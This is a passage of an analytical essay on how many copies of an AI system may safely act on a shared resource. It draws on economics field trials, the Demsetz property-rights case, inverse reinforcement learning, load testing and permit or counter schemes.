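Even a model that usually identified the problem and acted on it might not save the lake. If at most seven of a thousand copies may use the hook, the other 993 have to leave it alone. If each copy independently has a 0.7% chance of using it, the average number of users is seven, but there is about a 40% chance of eight or more. A model that held back 95% of the time would look responsible in almost any test, but about 50 of the thousand copies would use the hook.

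Huynh and colleagues never saw six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite miss the target when they played together. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. The other five had contributed exactly their share, so the group would fall short if even one player didn't.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was reliable enough for the lake in one respect, since 99.7% of its copies in the main self-play experiment contributed exactly 2 units in every round. But they did so whether the risk was 0% or 100%, and a fixed habit like this protects the lake only if it happens to suit the number of copies.

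If the copies all reason alike, probably either nearly all of them will use the hook or nearly all will leave it behind. Leaving it behind is safe but wasteful, because seven could have used it. For seven to use it, the copies would have to know about each other or follow an operator who assigned the places.

The reply from text is therefore right about what a model can learn. Text can contain the limit, models can follow a limit that appears in the prompt, and several correctly answer which choice has the higher payoff when asked. There is much less evidence that a model will recall such a limit during an unrelated task and hold back because of it. In the closest case, the job queue, the agents didn't hold back. That doesn't show that models can't, since most of the experiments used small or old models, and no one seems to have tested the strongest ones on a threshold problem that the prompt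 doesn't point out. Until someone does, an operator can't infer from a model's good answers about overfishing that a thousand copies of it would avoid overfishing a lake.

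## What would make the rule learnable?

The proof about demonstrations applies only if the recordings cover a few small group sizes and nothing links those sizes to larger ones. An operator can therefore look for recordings of larger groups, create them, ask people about larger groups, or find an assumption that links large groups to small ones. If none of that works, the operator can still limit how many copies of the AI act.

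### Where the number already varies

The number of people acting varies more in ordinary life than it does on John's lake. One tent in a remote valley bothers nobody, but fifty tents in another valley foul the stream, and campers behave differently in the two places. Recordings from both valleys would show a learner what people do when there is one tent and when there are fifty.

But comparing the valleys shows the effect of numbers only if they are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. A valley that attracts fifty tents is probably near a road and may have a warden. If people camp anywhere in the remote valley but keep to marked pitches in the popular one, the learner can't tell whether they are responding to the other tents or to the warden. In a crowd, each act also affects more people. One loud radio is fine on an empty beach and annoying on a full one, even though n, the number of people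 acting, is 1 in both cases.

In some historical cases, a norm changed as an activity grew. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) uses research by the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock to describe one such case among the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. Before the fur trade, they hunted for food and for the few furs their families needed. Anyone could hunt freely, and Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in missionaries' accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48. Then European traders began to buy furs, and hunting increased sharply. By the early 18th century, families near Quebec were dividing up the land, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests so that they would not encroach on each other's land.

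Demsetz explains this in much the same way someone might explain a permission that depends on scale. Every successful hunt left less game for others, but while people hunted little, the loss was too small to justify a rule. Similar territories did not develop on the southwestern plains, where no animal had comparable commercial value and the herds wandered widely.

The price of furs and the amount of hunting rose together, so a learner would have records only of low prices with little hunting and high prices with a lot of hunting. "Hunt freely until the animals run short" and "hunt freely until a pelt is worth guarding" fit those records equally well, but they differ on whether thousands of programs may do something that earns almost nothing. A starving hunter could eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail, which suggests that value mattered. Demsetz also doesn't say whether hunting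 increased because there were more hunters or because each one killed more.

Anthropologists disagree about whether family hunting territories existed before Europeans arrived, according to a summary by the historian Michel Morin quoted in *Native hunting districts* (2014), a post on a legal history blog. If the territories did exist by then, the growth of hunting didn't create them. *Common Property Resources and Hunting Territories* proposes that control passes from the community to families as people use a resource more intensively, so what looked like free hunting may have been hunting under community rules. In the same model, control can break down when outsiders intrude, so heavy use can lead to strict territories in one place and uncontrolled hunting in another.

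Even on Demsetz's account, the new norm took about a century to settle. A learner that depends on such records has to wait until people have lived with the larger numbers.

### Varying the number on purpose

An experimenter can separate the effect of the number of people acting from other influences by setting that number at random. Economists have had to do this because helping a few people doesn't show what would happen if everyone got the same help. In a town with 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, for example, training might make someone twice as likely to get a job as an untrained rival, but if all 100 were trained, they would still be competing for the same 40 vacancies.

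| People trained | Chance of a job with training | Chance of a job without training | People who find jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 40 |
| 1 | 79% | 40% | 40 |
| 50 | 53% | 27% | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | – | 40 |

A trial with one trainee would suggest that training nearly doubles a person's chances, but training everyone achieves nothing.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, looked for this effect in France, where the government was paying private agencies to help graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. They could then compare people without an offer in areas where some of their rivals had one with people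 in areas where nobody did.

J-PAL, a network of researchers who use randomized trials to study poverty, reports that after eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than people in the same areas who were not. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have such work than job seekers in areas where nobody got help. The offer therefore raised people's chance of long-term work by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme. In the most competitive job markets, people not offered help were 7.7 points behind. After twelve months, the gains had disappeared. In an ordinary trial, which compares people within the same area, the 2.5 points would have counted as a success.

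The experiment shows less about how the harm grows with the number of people helped. Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in the harm to people without an offer between areas with a low share of offers and areas with a high one, perhaps because they had too little data. The 2.1-point figure was significant only at the 10% level. Even the 100% areas were far from a market in which everyone got help, because only about a third of those with an offer enrolled and eligible graduates were also competing with other job seekers. The sample of almost 30,000 people was large enough to suggest that helping some job seekers hurts others, but not to show how that harm changes as more people are helped, which matters most in a threshold problem.

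Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse how to design such trials. They call the share of a group that receives the treatment its *saturation*. If every group has the same saturation, the trial can't identify any effect that people have on each other, however many groups it includes. Recordings that all come from one actor count have the same defect. With several saturations, one of which is zero, researchers can estimate the total effect at saturation p:

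total effect = p × (effect on the treated) + (1 − p) × (effect on the untreated),

where both effects are relative to groups in which nobody gets the treatment. In the town with 50 trainees, this is 0.5 × 13.3 + 0.5 × (−13.3) = 0.

Spreading the groups over several saturations makes the estimate of the average treatment effect less precise. To measure how an effect changes with saturation, Baird and colleagues recommend dividing the groups equally between one low and one high saturation. When outcomes within a group are otherwise unrelated, the best pair is about 15% and 85%. This design works well if the effect grows steadily with saturation. If harm instead begins at a threshold, the design could show that the threshold lies between 15% and 85%, but could not locate it more precisely.

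These designs also assume that what happens in one group doesn't affect the others. *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021), a paper about trials for predicting what happens when everyone follows the same policy, makes this assumption too. The assumption would fail for two lakes joined by a river, or for copies of a program that all trade in one market.

### Varying the number of copies

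An AI developer can run a similar experiment in simulation. It could set up several hundred identical test environments, randomly assign 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies of its system to each, and measure the results. Random assignment would keep the tasks and customers similar, on average, for each number of copies.

How much a test reveals depends on what its environment contains. If the copies will share a job queue or a mail server, the developer can put the real software in the test and find out how many copies overload it. A simulated lake collapses at whatever number its builder chose, so the developer has to find the real limit elsewhere. The test also doesn't show what happens with more copies than the developer ran.

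### Comparing people in different conditions

Varying the number can also help a learner that infers people's goals from their behaviour. A person's choice depends both on the immediate reward of an act and on the value of the situation it leads to, and recordings from one environment don't separate the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for a model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better action. Whatever values v a learner assigns to the possible situations, there is exactly one reward function f that fits both those values and the observed behaviour:

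f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a person chooses action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The sum is over every s′. The number γ is the weight people give to the future, and λ measures how random their choices are. Since the learner can choose v freely, many reward functions fit.

Cao and colleagues also prove that if two people have the same rewards but act in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour determines those rewards, except for a constant that affects no decision. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three such people are enough.

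Changing the number of users can provide the second environment, because it changes how much one more user harms the fish stock. Suppose λ is 1, and vacationers choose the new hook 73% of the time when one more user can't hurt the stock. Under the model, the new hook is then worth 1 point more to them than the old one. Now suppose they choose it only 27% of the time when one more user would raise the chance of a collapse by 10 percentage points. The new hook's advantage has dropped from 1 to −1, so the added risk lowers its value to them by 2 points, and a certain collapse would lower it by 20. The learner can infer how bad people think a collapse would be without ever seeing one, but it must know how much each user adds to the risk.

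Comparing one user with two wouldn't work, because the stock is safe in both cases and the environments hardly differ. When environments are this similar, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The method also requires people at both lakes to want the same things and to understand their effect on the fish. If people fish for food at one lake and for fun at the other, the learner could mistake a difference in their needs for a difference in how much they fear a collapse.

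### Asking about numbers nobody has seen

A researcher can ask whether fishing would be permissible with a thousand users, even if no more than two have ever fished at once. Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people by changing a story. If someone's answer can only switch from "permissible" to "wrong" as the number of users rises, five questions are enough to find their limit among the 19 possible maximums that fit the recordings from the lake. Each question is about a number near the middle of the remaining range, and the answer rules out roughly half of it. Testing the five numbers on real lakes instead could kill the fish in every lake.

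Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, propose asking people for facts rather than moral verdicts. They argue that what people do or approve of can't by itself show what is right, so ethics has to supply the test and observation has to supply the facts. One of their tests is whether a person's reasons for an act would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would add security, and he could no longer get away with it. To check this, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft, though the answers are only as good as the owners' knowledge.

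Their second example is more like the lake than the theft example is, because even a single theft has a victim. An ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, even when there is no emergency, to arrive sooner. One driver who does this causes little trouble, but if every ambulance driver did it, other motorists might start to ignore sirens. Surveying those motorists could show whether they would.

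Shop owners and motorists are good people to ask because the outcome depends on their own reactions, although people don't always react as they expect to. On the lake, the outcome depends on how fast the fish breed, so a biologist's answer would be more reliable than a vacationer's.

This test can miss harm to other people. John's motor oil would still raise his profits if everyone used it, so it passes, even though the fish would die. Kim and colleagues also require people to choose the ethical option with the highest expected utility, but this requirement wouldn't stop John either, since his boat alone does no harm. The requirement could stop an operator. In their examples about self-driving vehicles, the software's designer makes the decision, and that choice covers every copy.

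*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns a related test into a formal logic that a program could apply. In the main example, Karli wants to borrow money for a trip by promising to repay it, although she doesn't intend to. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so her plan would fail. The program can reach that conclusion only if someone supplies facts about how people would respond. It also tests only the case where everyone with the same purpose acts, so it can't produce a limit such as seven.

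### When only the total matters

If harm depends only on the aggregate load, n × r, one busy actor can stand in for many slower ones. Engineers use this idea when they test a website before it opens by having one machine send requests at an increasing rate. Suppose the site works normally up to 1,000 requests a second and fails above that. If each copy of an AI system sends two requests a second, the site can serve 1,000 / 2 = 500 copies, so a test with only one machine can find a limit on the number of actors.

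If the lake's stock survives two people who use the hook every day, it should also survive 14 people who each use it one day a week. To test a larger load, the two people could each use several hooks at once.

The substitution can fail, as with a lift that safely holds ten people. One person who rides it 200 times in a day takes as many rides as 20 people who ride it ten times each, but only the 20 people can overload it, by all getting in at once. Similarly, a machine that sends requests one after another won't show whether a website can handle many connections at once.

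Whether the actors are different people can also matter. A restaurant owner who posts 1,000 glowing reviews under her own name will persuade hardly anyone, but 1,000 reviews that appear to come from different customers could fill the restaurant. Baird and colleagues make the weaker assumption that average outcomes depend on what share of a group receives the treatment but not on which people receive it.

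The substitution also works better for learning about harm than about permission. If John fished with 14 hooks, his neighbours might object to his greed even if the fish population were safe. A learner that treated him as equivalent to 14 people with one hook each might then forbid those 14 people to fish, even though the neighbours would allow it.

An operator can partly test the assumption by comparing one person who fishes four days a week with two people who fish two days each. If the stock responds differently, the assumption is false. If it responds the same way, the assumption could still fail at higher loads.

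### Acting without knowing the limit

An operator who can't find the limit can stay within the observed range by sending at most two copies to the lake and having them fish no more than people do. This prevents a collapse but can waste a lot. In the invented lake example, sending two copies instead of 20 loses 18 points if there is no limit but gains 202 if the limit is seven. Caution therefore scores better on average if the chance of that limit is above 18/220, or about 8%.

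Most things that software does in large numbers are probably harmless, as is wanting to be a dentist. Suppose an operator applies this caution to 1,000 different activities with the same gains and losses as the lake example, and only ten of them have a limit. The operator saves 2,020 points on those ten and loses 17,820 on the other 990. It makes more sense to be cautious only where many actors draw on something scarce, such as fish or a reviewer's time.

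The operator could also add copies gradually and watch for trouble. This works well for a job queue, which recovers when the programs stop. It is riskier on the lake, where a collapse may be permanent and total utility shows no sign of trouble before the threshold. Doubling the number of copies from two to four and then to eight would overshoot the limit of seven. Adding one copy each summer would be safer, and counting the fish in the lake might reveal a decline before catches fall.

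Once the operator has chosen a limit, the copies need a way to stay within it. One option is a shared counter, which each copy raises before using the hook and lowers afterwards. A copy that finds the counter at seven has to wait. The program must check and raise the counter in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could read "six" at the same moment and both start fishing, bringing the total to eight.

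Another option is a quota. The operator issues seven permits, and a copy may use the hook only while it holds one. If the copies fish at different rates, each permit can specify a number of hook-days instead. Permits should also expire, so that a copy that crashes doesn't keep its permit forever.

Permits also make the rule easier to learn from demonstrations. A person fishing alone may or may not have a permit, so recordings of people with and without permits could teach a system to cast only when it has one. The system wouldn't have to learn how permission depends on n, because whoever sets the number of permits has already settled that. But permits or a counter can't limit another operator's copies unless all the operators share one register, much as a fishing authority issues licences for a whole lake.

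These approaches work best together. A biologist could estimate how much fishing the lake can bear, a few people could test the estimate by fishing heavily on an isolated pond, and permits could keep the copies below the limit.

| Approach | What it can reveal | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use existing variation | How people behave at the counts that have occurred | Nothing else important changes with the number | Prices, places or rules change too, as in the fur trade |
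| Vary the number in an experiment | The outcomes at the counts tested | Groups don't affect each other, and any simulation is realistic | Harm that the simulation's builder has to specify |
| Ask people | Judgments and predictions about any count | Respondents understand what would happen | Unfamiliar effects, or reactions that people mispredict |
| Use rate in place of number | The harm many actors would do, from a few busy ones | Only the total load matters | Actors who act at the same moment, or whose separate identities matter |
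| Cap the number of copies | Nothing about the limit itself | The cap is low enough and covers every actor | Harmless activities that it restricts, and copies run by others |
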